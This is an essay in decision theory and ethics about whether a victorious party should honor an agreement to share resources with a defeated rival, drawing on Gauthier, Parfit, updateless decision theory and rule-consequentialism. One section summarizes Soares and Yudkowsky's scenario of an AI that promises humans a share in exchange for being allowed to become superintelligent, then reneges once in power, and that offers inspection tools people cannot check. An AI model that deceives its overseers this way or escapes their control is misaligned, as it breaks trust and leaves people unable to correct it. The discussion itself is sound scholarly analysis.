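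It was rational for the man to take the drug, and Gauthier thought that the crazy acts it caused were rational too, partly because they help to convince the robber. So Parfit supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts then do only harm, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a disposition that the man benefits from having. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and most readers will agree.

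Gauthier argued more generally, when discussing nuclear deterrence, that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. He was replying to David Lewis, who had granted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that retaliating would be. Parfit answers that the intention or disposition is enough for such a policy to succeed, and that the acts are its unwelcome side effects. In the same way, B signed because A was disposed to pay, and the transfer itself comes later and persuades nobody.

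The cases differ in an important way, though, because B bargained for A's payment and nobody bargained for the burnt manuscripts. Parfit says that talk of commitment makes sense for promises in a way it doesn't for threats. But this difference concerns what A owes B, so it supports the idea that the promise itself binds A. It doesn't strengthen the argument that A should pay because being trustworthy was good for A.

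### Kagan's objection

In an early version of his argument, Gauthier began with the standard theory that an act is rational if it has the best expected outcome for the agent. He then argued that it would be better for people to believe his own theory. By the standard theory, it is therefore rational for them to believe his, and he concluded from this that his theory was true.

Parfit reports an objection that the philosopher Shelly Kagan made in a letter. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, what it implies we should believe doesn't matter. Either way, that implication is no evidence for Gauthier's theory.

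Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that accepting his view would be better for us. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, they would have good reason to acquire that belief, but it would still be false. A's members might similarly have done well to believe that keeping the promise would be rational, since B would then have trusted them, but that wouldn't show that keeping it is rational.

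Dean (1997), in *A Defence of Constrained Maximization*, thinks the dilemma can be avoided. Gauthier distinguishes parametric choices, in which only the agent's own behavior varies, from strategic choices, in which others respond to what the agent does or is likely to do. The standard theory and Gauthier's agree about parametric choices. If choosing a general policy is parametric, the standard theory could be right about that choice while Gauthier's is correct overall.

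This reply answers Kagan, but it may not help B. After a total victory, nobody is left to adjust their behavior to A's, so A's choice whether to share looks parametric. If it is, both theories recommend that A keep everything. A defender could say that the choice is still strategic because B signed in response to what it expected A to choose. But that would mean judging the choice from a time before B signed, and the defender would have to explain why A should do that now.

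Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, argues that Parfit and Gauthier disagree about whether a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational. Parfit begins with an aim and judges dispositions and acts separately by how well they serve it, so the best disposition can sometimes produce a bad act. Gauthier needs an act to be rational because the person doing it is rational, which makes more sense in a theory that begins with an ideal of a rational agent. But he also begins with an aim, since his reason for being constrained is that it serves the agent's aims best.

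Darwall compares Parfit's approach with act-consequentialism, which can also approve of a habit while condemning an act that comes from it. An act-consequentialist winner therefore can't accept Gauthier's argument without first giving up part of its view.

### Gauthier's revision and resolute choice

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier changed his theory so that it would no longer endorse carrying out disastrous threats. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) explains the new test. It is rational to form an intention only if the agent expects to be better off acting on it than if they had never formed it. It is rational to carry it out only if they still expect this when the time comes.

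Hume's farmer passes this test. Once his neighbor has helped with his harvest, the farmer would do better to stay at home, but returning the help still leaves him better off than if he had never promised it. If a threat to retaliate fails to prevent an attack, carrying it out leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so both the threat and the retaliation are irrational.

An agreement to share resembles the failed threat more than the farmers' exchange. If A would have won anyway, sharing leaves it with 5,000 units instead of the 10,000 it would have had without the agreement. MacIntosh describes a similar case, in which you can make a partner 80% likely to cooperate by committing yourself completely to cooperating in return. If the partner cheats you anyway, you still have to cooperate. Gauthier admitted that his revised theory rules out commitments of this kind. By the same reasoning,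 it rules out insurance that the lucky party pays for only after learning that it was lucky. This is a serious defect in a theory of agreements, and it makes the revised theory less useful to B than the old one.

MacIntosh argues that neither theory would lead A to pay anyway. In both, A's original aims are the standard for assessing intentions, and those aims don't change when B signs. Intending to pay serves them best before B signs, but once B has done its part, intending to renege does. A should therefore switch intentions, and since B can foresee this, B shouldn't sign.

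Dean rejects this kind of objection. He thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation arises. That is a good reply to a winner who treats victory as a surprise. But it assumes that A should keep judging policies from the standpoint it had before the outcome, as updateless choice also does.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice has a similar requirement. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted it, without asking at each step whether it could now do better. If A and B are both known to be resolute, they can get the whole gain from an agreement to share, which they couldn't if they reconsidered at every step. But A already has everything its resoluteness could bring, and will wonder what it would now lose by reconsidering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that critics of Gauthier and McClennen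 question what it means to bind oneself in this way. It also describes cases where doing so would serve neither an agent's short-run nor its long-run interest, and judges this approach the least influential of those it surveys for reconciling morality with self-interest.

### Changing what the winner wants

MacIntosh's own solution is for A to change its aims before it signs. He thinks it is rational to do whatever best serves the aims one has when acting. So if A can get B to sign only by really intending to keep the agreement, A's current aims give it reason to adopt slightly different ones. A should still want what it wanted before, but when it has given its word to get someone's cooperation, it should want to keep its word more than it wants those other things.

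After the victory, keeping its promise best serves A's new aims. A has no reason to change those aims back, because that would stop it from keeping the promise, which it now wants to do. It never has to act against what it wants at the time. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent wouldn't need a drug or hypnotist to change its desires, because they would adjust by themselves, much as beliefs adjust to evidence.

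Real values probably can't be changed so easily. If A is devoted to the glory of its god, its members can't start caring more about an agreement with unbelievers just because that would be useful. Even if they could, they might regard the change as apostasy. MacIntosh anticipates the objection that changing one's aims in this way is bad faith, and argues that the objection leads to contradictions, because aims that someone must never change can forbid the steps that would best advance them. That may be right, but members of a system who regard their aims as correct, and not merely as their own, will find the argument very hard to accept.

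The proposal also helps B only if A changed its aims before signing. If A won with its old aims intact, MacIntosh's theory might imply that A missed a chance to become a better partner, but it gives A no reason to keep the agreement now. Even with the new aims, A would break the agreement if it discovered that its commitment could never have made B more likely to cooperate. After winning, A might persuade itself that this was the case because B was frightened enough to sign with anyone.

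Still, MacIntosh is right that for keeping the last promise to be rational, the winner would have to care about keeping its word, not just have a habit of keeping it. If a winner with only the habit were offered a harmless pill that would remove it, the winner should take the pill, because the habit is about to lose it 5,000 units and will bring no further benefit. A winner that cares about keeping its word will refuse a pill that would remove that concern, because taking it would lead the winner to do something it thinks is wrong.

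Suppose there is no pill and the habit is too strong to break. A will then keep the promise, which is all B needs, but the habit doesn't give A a reason to keep it. Parfit says that if he can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, that may exempt him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make it rational to get himself killed. A person can have most reason to do something that their own desires and dispositions prevent them from doing.

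B shouldn't count on the habit lasting, either. A winner with 10,000 units can retrain its officials, rewrite its laws or, if it is a machine, perhaps alter itself. B would be much safer dealing with a system that values keeping promises for its own sake and wouldn't want to change. That value would still have to outweigh what the system loses by sharing, so it would have to be far stronger in a linear winner than in a logarithmic one.

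### Integrity for consequentialists

A consequentialist might try to get the benefits of trustworthiness without adding promise-keeping to its values. *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) proposes still choosing the action with the best consequences, but evaluating each action as if choosing it made everyone know that one is the sort of person who would choose it.

Christiano also considers what people knew in the past about how he would act. When deciding whether to share a friend's secret, he considers the harm that would have come from the friend knowing he would share it. The friend would probably never have told him, and losing that confidence is usually worse than whatever he would gain by sharing the secret. He would still break a promise if the benefits outweighed all the harms, including those from the other person having foreseen it.

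Christiano doesn't believe that his choices change the past. People form their opinions of him from his record, his reputation, the conduct of similar people, their reasoning about him and their attempts to read his character. He thinks nearly all of these give him a reason to behave well. His behavior will affect his record and reputation, and if people read his character without bias, being someone who would keep faith leads them to believe that he would. He suggests that together these influences justify much the same choices as he would make if he imagined that his choices could affect the past.

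He also argues that people have reason to behave well even when they probably won't be caught. Suppose Alice has only a 5% chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly, instead of 50%. If she does notice, she should react about ten times as strongly, both to deter him and because she has so little other evidence of how he behaves when he thinks he is safe. Bob's incentive to behave well therefore falls much less than the chance of detection.

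This is a good reason to be honest in nearly all of life, but it doesn't transfer easily to A. Alice can still respond if she finds out, but B can't do anything even if it finds out everything. Christiano accepts giving up a tiny amount of value for simple, dependable integrity, but 5,000 units is not tiny. Several of the influences he lists also require someone whose future opinion matters. The one that still applies best after a total victory is that B judged A correctly because A really was going to keep the agreement. As Christiano says, some of his considerations count only for people who reject causal decision theory, the view that one should judge an act only by what it causes.

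Christiano's test favors paying only if A imagines that it doesn't yet know who won, as he imagines not knowing whether his friend will tell him the secret. A then compares 3.70 with 2.0 and pays. But if A knows it has won, it would prefer that B had foreseen its reneging and refused to sign, because A would then have 10,000 units and no debt. So this kind of integrity supports the agreement if it makes sense for a winner to set aside what it has learned, which is a question about policies rather than character.

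### Whether honor is a human quirk

If B's best hope is a winner that values keeping its word, B's prospects depend on how common such winners are. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI is unlikely to be one. They imagine an AI that is indifferent to people but that people could still shut down. It offers them a large share of the universe in exchange for letting it become superintelligent. They think people should refuse, because a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to hand over the share and probably no sense of honor either.

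On their account, honor was useful because people who kept their word got more chances to make deals, but the benefits of a good reputation came much later. It would have been hard for natural selection to produce people who kept their promises only when their reputation was at stake, and easier to produce people with a general dislike of lying and cheating. Honor after the other side has done its part is, on this account, a shortcut that happened to suit our ancestors. AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. An advanced AI would instead calculate when keeping its word was useful, and keep it only then.

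Soares and Yudkowsky add that human honor often fails when power becomes unequal. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans and drove them from their land once the tribes could no longer resist. But Soares and Yudkowsky concede that some European factions mostly kept their deals, and that many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. This matters for B because it means some human winners have kept deals with, or rewarded, people they no longer needed.

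The origin of honor doesn't settle what a particular winner has reason to do. If A is a human society whose members care about keeping their word, their own values give them a reason to keep the agreement, even if natural selection produced those values crudely. Parents don't stop loving their children when they learn why parental love evolved. So the argument is mainly a warning about minds that may never have valued honor.

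Honor may also be less of an accident than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. Heller and Sturrock (2019), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, model people who promise each other how hard they will work on a joint project and then decide how hard to work. The model leaves out reputation, but some people feel bad about falling short of what they promised, and partners can see how much this bothers each other. Evolution in the model favors a moderate dislike of reneging, because people with none can't make credible promises and people with too much can't adjust to what their partners do. In any stable population, everyone has at least some dislike of reneging, even when partners only rarely see each other's feelings.

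So a dislike of reneging can be useful in one-off dealings, provided that others sometimes detect it. Selecting AIs partly for how well other agents could trust them might produce a similar dislike. But B can take only modest encouragement from the model. It is about partners of equal standing who share a project, and it favors a moderate dislike, which might not be enough to make a winner give up half of everything. It would also be hard to select for a real dislike in an AI that could learn to fake one.

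Soares and Yudkowsky accept that promises could bind even an agent with no sense of honor if its partners could tell whether it would keep them. They and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that could read each other's code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might similarly be able to inspect each other and make a deal.

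People can't inspect an AI in this way. They would need to know what it will do after it has become far more intelligent, which the young AI may not know itself. Soares and Yudkowsky cautiously compare the later AI to an adult who feels no duty to keep promises made at age four. The comparison applies to other winners too. A had 10 units when it signed and has 10,000 now, and it may have new leaders, with new powers and very different ideas from the people who signed.

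This is a problem for the calculation that made trustworthiness look so easy to justify. The 52% was the chance that B correctly predicts what A will do after winning, and knowing A's character before the contest may not be enough to predict that. If B's prediction is no better than a coin toss, an A with logarithmic utility doesn't gain from being disposed to share after winning, even when it signs the agreement, so the argument fails whether or not Parfit's objection holds.

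## Checking whether to follow the policy chosen before the outcome was known

Suppose B did predict A correctly. After winning, A still has to decide whether to do what B predicted. On one view, called updateless choice, A should follow the policy that looked best before it learned who had won, which was to share if it won. By A's own values, that policy was worth more than keeping everything if it won, and A doesn't treat learning that it won as a reason to choose again. This reasoning applies even if A doesn't care about promises or expect future partners.

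Decision theorists test this view on two stories, one about a rescue and one about a coin.

### The hitchhiker who has already reached the city

The first story comes from Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

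Once the traveller is in the city, paying gets her nothing. But if she would then keep the money, she can work this out in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay. Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that she predicts her later choice by running through the same reasoning she will use when she makes it, so her prediction matches her choice. A traveller who would pay loses about $11,000 on average, mostly from the 1% chance that the driver wrongly takes her for a liar, while one who wouldn't pay loses about $990,000.

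A's position is similar to the traveller's if the agreement prevented a war, because B kept the peace expecting A to share, and A has already had the benefit. But if A signed as insurance against losing, then unlike the traveller, who was rescued, A owes 5,000 units for protection it turned out not to need.

### The coin that has already landed

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case closer to insurance. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You are hearing about the game for the first time, you will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effects.

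Before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth an expected $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100), while being someone who would refuse was worth nothing. Once you have lost the toss, paying just leaves you $100 poorer.

| Counterfactual mugging | Division between A and B |
|---|---|
| The coin lands tails | A wins |
| Omega asks for $100 | B's share of 5,000 units falls due, a loss of 0.30 on A's logarithmic scale |
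| On heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 | If B had won, it would have given A 5,000 units, a gain of 3.70 |
| Omega rewards only people who would pay on tails | B signs, or pays after winning, only if it expects that A would pay |

The argument for A sharing after it wins is that B would have shared with A if B had won. If A values resources logarithmically, it loses about a twelfth as much value by sharing as the policy would have brought it had it lost. If A values resources linearly, the two amounts are practically equal, so the policy is worth nothing as insurance. Its value then has to come from something else, such as avoiding a war.

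In Nesov's story, you never promised anything. Someone who thinks that A should share with B, but that you should refuse Omega, is probably relying on A's promise or the peace A enjoyed, not on the policy alone.

### What the rival theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, A should keep everything, because handing over units now can't cause B to have signed. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, given what the agent already knows. A knows that it has won, so learning that it is about to hand over 5,000 units would be bad news, and A should still keep everything. Under both theories, the traveller should keep her $1,000, and LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that both recommend refusing Omega.

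An agent using functional decision theory considers what would be different if its decision procedure gave a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two reliable calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other's answer changing too. Similarly, if B had an accurate model of A, then when A imagines reneging, it should also imagine that B foresaw it.

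An agent using functional decision theory still follows the earlier policy after seeing the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an agent facing two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees that both are full, and she still leaves the $1,000. A procedure that leaves it earns about $990,000 on average, compared with about $11,000 for one that takes it. She uses what she sees to identify which of her possible decisions she is making, but she still counts the outcomes in which she would have seen an empty box.

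If A reasons this way, it compares a procedure that keeps the agreement after a victory, worth 3.70, with one that doesn't, worth 2.0, and so it keeps the agreement. Updateless decision theory, which is closely related, recommends giving Omega the $100 for much the same reason. The LessWrong Wiki describes the decision as influencing both the heads branch and the tails branch.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even causal and evidential agents would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could, and that an agent who would have bound herself should act as if she had. They add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the full box, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want. But their main argument is that agents who follow their theory end up richer on average.

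Comparing results gives A a weaker reason to keep the agreement than it gives the traveller to pay. Travellers who would refuse to pay hardly ever reach the city, but value systems that would renege still win half their contests. When they win, they usually have no agreement to keep, because B predicted that they would renege, so they own 10,000 units and owe nothing. Among the winners, those that would renege therefore have the most units. Those that would share do better only when the comparison includes the value systems that lost.

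### What B's choice has to depend on

A has an updateless reason to share only if B's behaviour depended on what A would do. The table shows each policy's value to A before the outcome was known, assuming that B predicts A perfectly. For the linear system, the alternative to signing is the contest that destroys 20% of all resources.

| What B let depend on its reading of A | Logarithmic A would pay | Logarithmic A would renege | Linear A would pay | Linear A would renege |
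|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sign and keep the peace | 3.70 | 2.00 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Only whether to pay A after a B victory | 3.70 | 2.00 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nothing, and B would always pay | 3.70 | 3.85 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Nothing, and B would never pay | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

A winner with logarithmic utility has an updateless reason to share in the first two rows. A winner with linear utility has one only in the first row, because its only gain from the agreement was peace. In the last two rows, updateless choice favours reneging as strongly as causal decision theory does.

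This makes it risky for B to sign too readily. Signing was worthwhile for B even if it thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would share. But if B would have signed on those odds whatever A was really like, A can look back and conclude that its own decision made no difference to whether B signed, and so lose one of its reasons to keep the agreement.

The updateless reason to share also requires that B's signature depended on the procedure the winner now uses to choose. If A has changed greatly since it signed, it may now use a different procedure, and B's signature may not have depended on that one at all. The winner would then lack the updateless reason, though it might still owe B the share because A promised it.

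A has reason to keep the agreement after winning if B can predict with moderate accuracy whether A would keep it. When B uses that prediction to decide whether to sign, it must be right at least 52% of the time or so if A's values are logarithmic, and about 78% if they are linear. These are the same thresholds at which being trustworthy was worthwhile before the outcome was known. If the prediction affects only whether B would share after winning, the threshold is about 54% for logarithmic values, and even perfect accuracy isn't enough for linear ones.

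When the conditions hold, this reason can persuade winners that most other reasons can't, including those that don't respect B or care about keeping their word. A linear system that counts each unit in B's hands as −0.5 could gain 7,500 units' worth of value by reneging. But if it is updateless and B would otherwise have fought, it should still share, because before the outcome was known, the agreement was worth more to it than the contest.

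### Programs that check before they cooperate

FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will, shows how one agent's choice can depend on another's without outside enforcement. It is not obvious that this should work, because two programs that each tried to simulate the other would never finish. A program could avoid this problem by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would then end the cooperation.

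Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, get round this with Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that two FairBots both cooperate. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code alone. By the theorem, S therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

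The result still holds if the programs search only for proofs up to some sufficiently large length, so they don't need unlimited time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. A losing value system that would have signed the agreement with anyone is in the same position as those cooperators.

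In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky compare a superintelligent winner with no sense of honour to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else. It would keep its deals only with parties that could read its intentions. People couldn't rely on inspection tools the AI offered them, because they couldn't check the tools. Looking back, the AI could conclude that people would have released it whether or not it was going to keep the deal.

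That conclusion is reasonable for a winner with linear values facing people who can hardly read it. It is too pessimistic for winners in general, since a winner with logarithmic values needs its partner to read it only slightly better than chance. But the programs also make cooperation look easier than it is, because each one inspects the other's final code and then acts, whereas A has time to change between B's inspection and the day the share is due.

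### A compromise goal for rival AI developers

Some writers on AI have suggested that two companies racing to build superintelligence could use this reasoning to slow down. If both rush, neither is likely to keep control of what it builds, and everyone may die. Each company should therefore slow down and plan, if it wins, to have its AI work out whether the rival would have shared after winning. If so, the AI would pursue a compromise between the two companies' values. A company that would not have shared couldn't hide this from the other's superintelligence.

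The proposal avoids the difficulty of reading a mind that will later become far more intelligent, because the inspection happens after the victory, when the winner's AI is much more intelligent than the people it is judging. But the proposal belongs in the second row of the table, where the only thing at stake is whether the other side would have shared. It can give a reason to share to a company with diminishing values, but not to one with linear values, unless slowing down also depends on it.

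One objection is that neither company can bind itself before it wins. Its leaders can say they intend to share, but after a victory they or their successors would have nothing to gain by sharing. If they expect to renege, they should also expect the rival's AI to discover this, so they would gain nothing from the scheme by slowing down. Updateless leaders wouldn't need to bind themselves, so the objection depends on whether the people who run AI companies decide in this way, and there is little reason to assume that they do.

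The companies could also fail to agree on terms. Suppose that disaster is certain if both companies rush, and that a company rushing alone wins 80% of the time. If one company is determined to rush, the other does better to slow down and accept a 20% chance of winning than to rush too and get nothing. Each company then has an incentive to appear determined to rush, and both may end up rushing.

### Whether the winner can ignore its victory

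The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks functional decision theory gives insane advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse to pay. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options. A can say the same about insurance. It has already won the contest, so it can no longer choose to be protected against losing.

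Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better, since causal decision theory gives the better result to someone already in the situation. Functional agents may do better over a lifetime, but that bears on what kind of agent an engineer should build, and an engineer could get the same behaviour in other ways. An agent that reasons causally will still refuse to pay a blackmailer if it is proud enough to hate giving in, and will cooperate with its partner if it cares about them.

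A similar dispute concerns how people came to keep their word. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that situations like the hitchhiker's filter out minds that won't pay for past benefits, and that the survivors experience their willingness to pay as morality. A commenter replies that natural selection could have made people bad at lying and averse to breaking promises. Ordinary decision theory would then explain why the hitchhiker pays.

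For small promises, a dislike of breaking promises and an updateless reason to keep them predict the same behaviour. When a winner owes half of everything, the dislike may be too weak to make it share. An updateless reason doesn't weaken just because the stakes are high, since a larger share owed after winning also means a larger share received after losing. B would therefore like to know which of the two A has.

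Selection may not produce updateless agents. DiGiovanni, in a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that committing can be useful when it causes others to predict that you will cooperate. But it doesn't follow that you should pay when your commitment has no such influence. In a mugging that happens only once, people who pay just end up poorer, so selection should favour those who refuse.

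The theory is also unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what else would have been different if a decision procedure had given another answer. Schwarz objects that supposing another answer means supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows by ordinary logic. The idea is clear enough for two calculators doing the same sum, but much less so for a civilization whose negotiators argued for months before signing. A winner that wants to keep everything can easily persuade itself that the negotiators would have signed anyway.

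Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. So if A uses causal decision theory, it would not accept the policy argument as a reason to keep the agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a causal agent would want to stop using causal decision theory in future dilemmas of this kind, but not in any already under way. If A is such an agent, it would have to make that change before B decides whether to sign.

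### Which earlier beliefs count

An updateless winner ignores some of what it knows, so it needs a way to decide how much to ignore. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader imagines a second being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you choose your policy before knowing which being you will meet, then with Nesov's figures you should pay Omega only if the chance of meeting the other being is below about 33%. Another reader objects that you now know you are facing Omega. But if you may use that knowledge, you need a reason not to use the knowledge that the coin landed tails as well.

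A can exploit the same uncertainty. When it signed, its chance of winning was 50%, and an even split was a good deal. Late in the contest its chance may have been 99%, and it would then have refused any share below 91%. A winner looking for an excuse will pick the later date. The date of signing is the better choice, because B acted on its prediction of A then and gave up its other options.

Years before signing the agreement, A may have thought itself 95% likely to win. But it would also have accepted that it should treat the odds as even if good evidence later showed that they were. Its best policy for that case was still to sign and to share if it won.

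An earlier standpoint also brings in many other possible bargains. Before A knew anything about its own position, it might gladly have agreed to share with B, with a third value system it never met, and with others that never came to exist. If A had to honour all of these bargains, it could keep almost nothing for itself.

### Bargains that nobody made

In his wider theory of morality, Gauthier wanted constrained maximizers to keep the agreements they had made, and also to follow the principles that rational people would have agreed on in an ideal bargain. That bargain never took place, and people would have agreed to countless things in some situation or other. For example, you would have promised to walk backwards every Tuesday if an eccentric millionaire had paid you enough, but since he never did, you have no reason to walk backwards. Gauthier has to explain why the ideal bargain binds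 people when the millionaire's doesn't.

He answered that following these principles brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people who already value voluntary association, but it gives a winner that cares only about its god, or only about pleasure, no reason to hold back.

Some people choose to honour hypothetical agreements. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) discusses how the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy should divide its money between worldviews, such as one that gives great weight to animals and one that gives them almost none. Karnofsky imagines people with these different values negotiating before they know how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the rest should put some of it into the others' causes.

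Karnofsky guesses that giving ten times as much to a typical cause would achieve only about twice as much. If so, a rich donor who splits her money equally among ten worldviews achieves about half as much for her own as she would by funding it alone. But before anyone knew which worldview would have the rich donor, each had only a one in ten chance of being funded if there was no sharing. At that point, each could expect sharing to achieve about five times as much for it as not sharing.

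In 2018 Open Philanthropy used the term "fairness agreements" for deals that its worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. For example, a worldview focused on the long-term future and one focused on the present might have agreed that the first would get more money if the risk of civilization collapsing turned out to be high, and the second if it turned out to be low. Open Philanthropy could then look at the actual risk and divide its money as if they had made that deal.

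This is a thoughtful way to treat views one finds plausible, and Open Philanthropy was drawn to several of them. But nobody had signed an agreement or given anything up expecting something in return. Open Philanthropy had to choose both the imaginary moment of ignorance and the terms, and it considered several rules for dividing the money without settling on one. A has much less freedom because its agreement has a date and sets the share at 5,000 units. B also risked having to give up that share itself.

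## Checking what a rule-consequentialist winner must do

If A is a rule-consequentialist, it also has very little choice about keeping the agreement, since "keep your promises" is among the first rules such a theory supports. The theory judges acts by the best general rules, so an act can be wrong even if it does more good than any alternative. A can therefore agree that keeping all 10,000 units would have the better outcome and still conclude that it must give B its share.

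### Hooker's code

Brad Hooker, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism, defended the leading modern version of the theory in a 2000 book. On this version, an act is wrong when it breaks the code of rules that could be expected to do the most good if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept it.

People who accept a rule have internalized it, so they want to follow it and feel guilty if they don't. Others can then rely on them, and Hooker counts this assurance among the rule's benefits. He counts the burden of teaching the rule against it. Suppose a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people accepted it, but teaching it would take away 7 units of good instead of 1. The simple code is then better by 1 unit. Hooker considers teaching new generations so that the difficulty of overcoming people's existing prejudices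 doesn't count against a good code.

He suggests that about 90% would count as nearly everyone. If everyone accepted the code and followed it perfectly, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and do no good, so the best code would not include them. Assuming that some people reject the code gives a reason to include rules for dealing with them.

### How rules make promises reliable

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, John Harsanyi (1977) compares act-utilitarians with rule-utilitarians, who choose rules by their effect on total or average welfare. In his example, 1,000 voters favour an important measure, 800 oppose it, and voting is slightly inconvenient. If the supporters are act-utilitarians, each takes the others' choices as fixed, sees that one more vote will almost certainly make no difference, and stays at home, so the measure fails. Rule-utilitarian supporters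 choose a single strategy for all of them, so they compare everybody voting with nobody voting, and they all vote.

Harsanyi thinks rules matter even more for promises. An act-utilitarian considering whether to break a promise counts only the damage that one breach would do to trust, which is usually small. A rule-utilitarian asks what would happen if everyone knew that the rule allowed people to break promises in similar circumstances. People would then be less sure what to expect from one another, and less willing to do anything now for a reward later. He assumes everyone would know the rule because anyone can work out which rule is best.

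B benefits from the assumption that its decision to sign depended on what A was like, because the argument for following a policy chosen in advance fails if B would have signed anyway. A rule-consequentialist winner can't break the agreement on those grounds. It judges a rule by what people would do if they knew about it, so whether B read A correctly makes no difference.

### Two rules for winners

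A and B might accept the rule "keep every division" or the rule "keep divisions unless you have won for good". The exception in the second rule cancels the loser's whole share after a permanent victory, so a party that knew about it would have no reason to sign. The table shows what each rule is worth to each side before the outcome, by that side's own values.

| Values of both sides | "Keep every division" | "Keep divisions unless you have won for good" |
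|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.70 | 2.00 |
| Linear, and a contest destroys nothing | 5,000 | 5,000.5 |
| Linear, and a contest destroys 20% | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| The same, with rival use at −0.5 a unit | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| The same, with rival use at −2 a unit | −5,000 | −4,000 |

With logarithmic values, each side loses the entire 1.70 that the agreement was worth if the code includes the exception. The second row is nearly a tie, and Hooker breaks ties in favour of the code closest to conventional morality, which would mean keeping the agreement. In the last row, neither side should have signed, because each hates the other's projects so much that it would rather fight and see resources destroyed than guarantee its rival half of them.

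The table assumes that A measures a rule's consequences by its own values. Harsanyi instead averages everyone's satisfaction, as judged by someone with an equal chance of being in anyone's position. If the two logarithmic scales are comparable, sharing gives an average of 3.70 and reneging an average of 2.0. These figures are the same as before because A and B each had an equal chance of being in either position when they signed.

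But a winner that used Harsanyi's standard would hardly need rules here. Sharing gives A and B 7.40 between them, against 4.00 if A keeps everything, so an act-utilitarian who counted B's satisfaction equally would share too. The rule matters more if both value resources linearly. The total is then about 10,000 whoever holds the resources, and the reason for a rule of sharing is to prevent a contest that would waste 2,000.

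A winner that cares only about its own god would apply Hooker's formula differently. It would judge that the best code for 90% of each new generation to accept is one that devotes everything to that god. Hooker's new generations begin with no moral education, so the winner needn't count the effort of converting anyone. Once people had accepted this code, the winner would have few rivals left to share with.

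A can reach a rule about sharing only by accepting that its rivals won't adopt its religion. Harsanyi's version allows for this, because his rule-utilitarians choose a common strategy for themselves but take as given the strategies of people who don't share their theory. A must then choose a rule for its own side, knowing that B will sign only if that rule requires A to share if it wins. The table treats the two sides this way.

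### When only the winner is left

After total victory, there may be nobody besides A whose acceptance of a rule could matter. If A is a civilization, it still has new generations who make promises to one another, but they will never have another rival to share with. Hooker's reasoning about punishment then counts against B, because a special rule about keeping agreements to share would take effort to teach and do no good if no more such agreements will be made.

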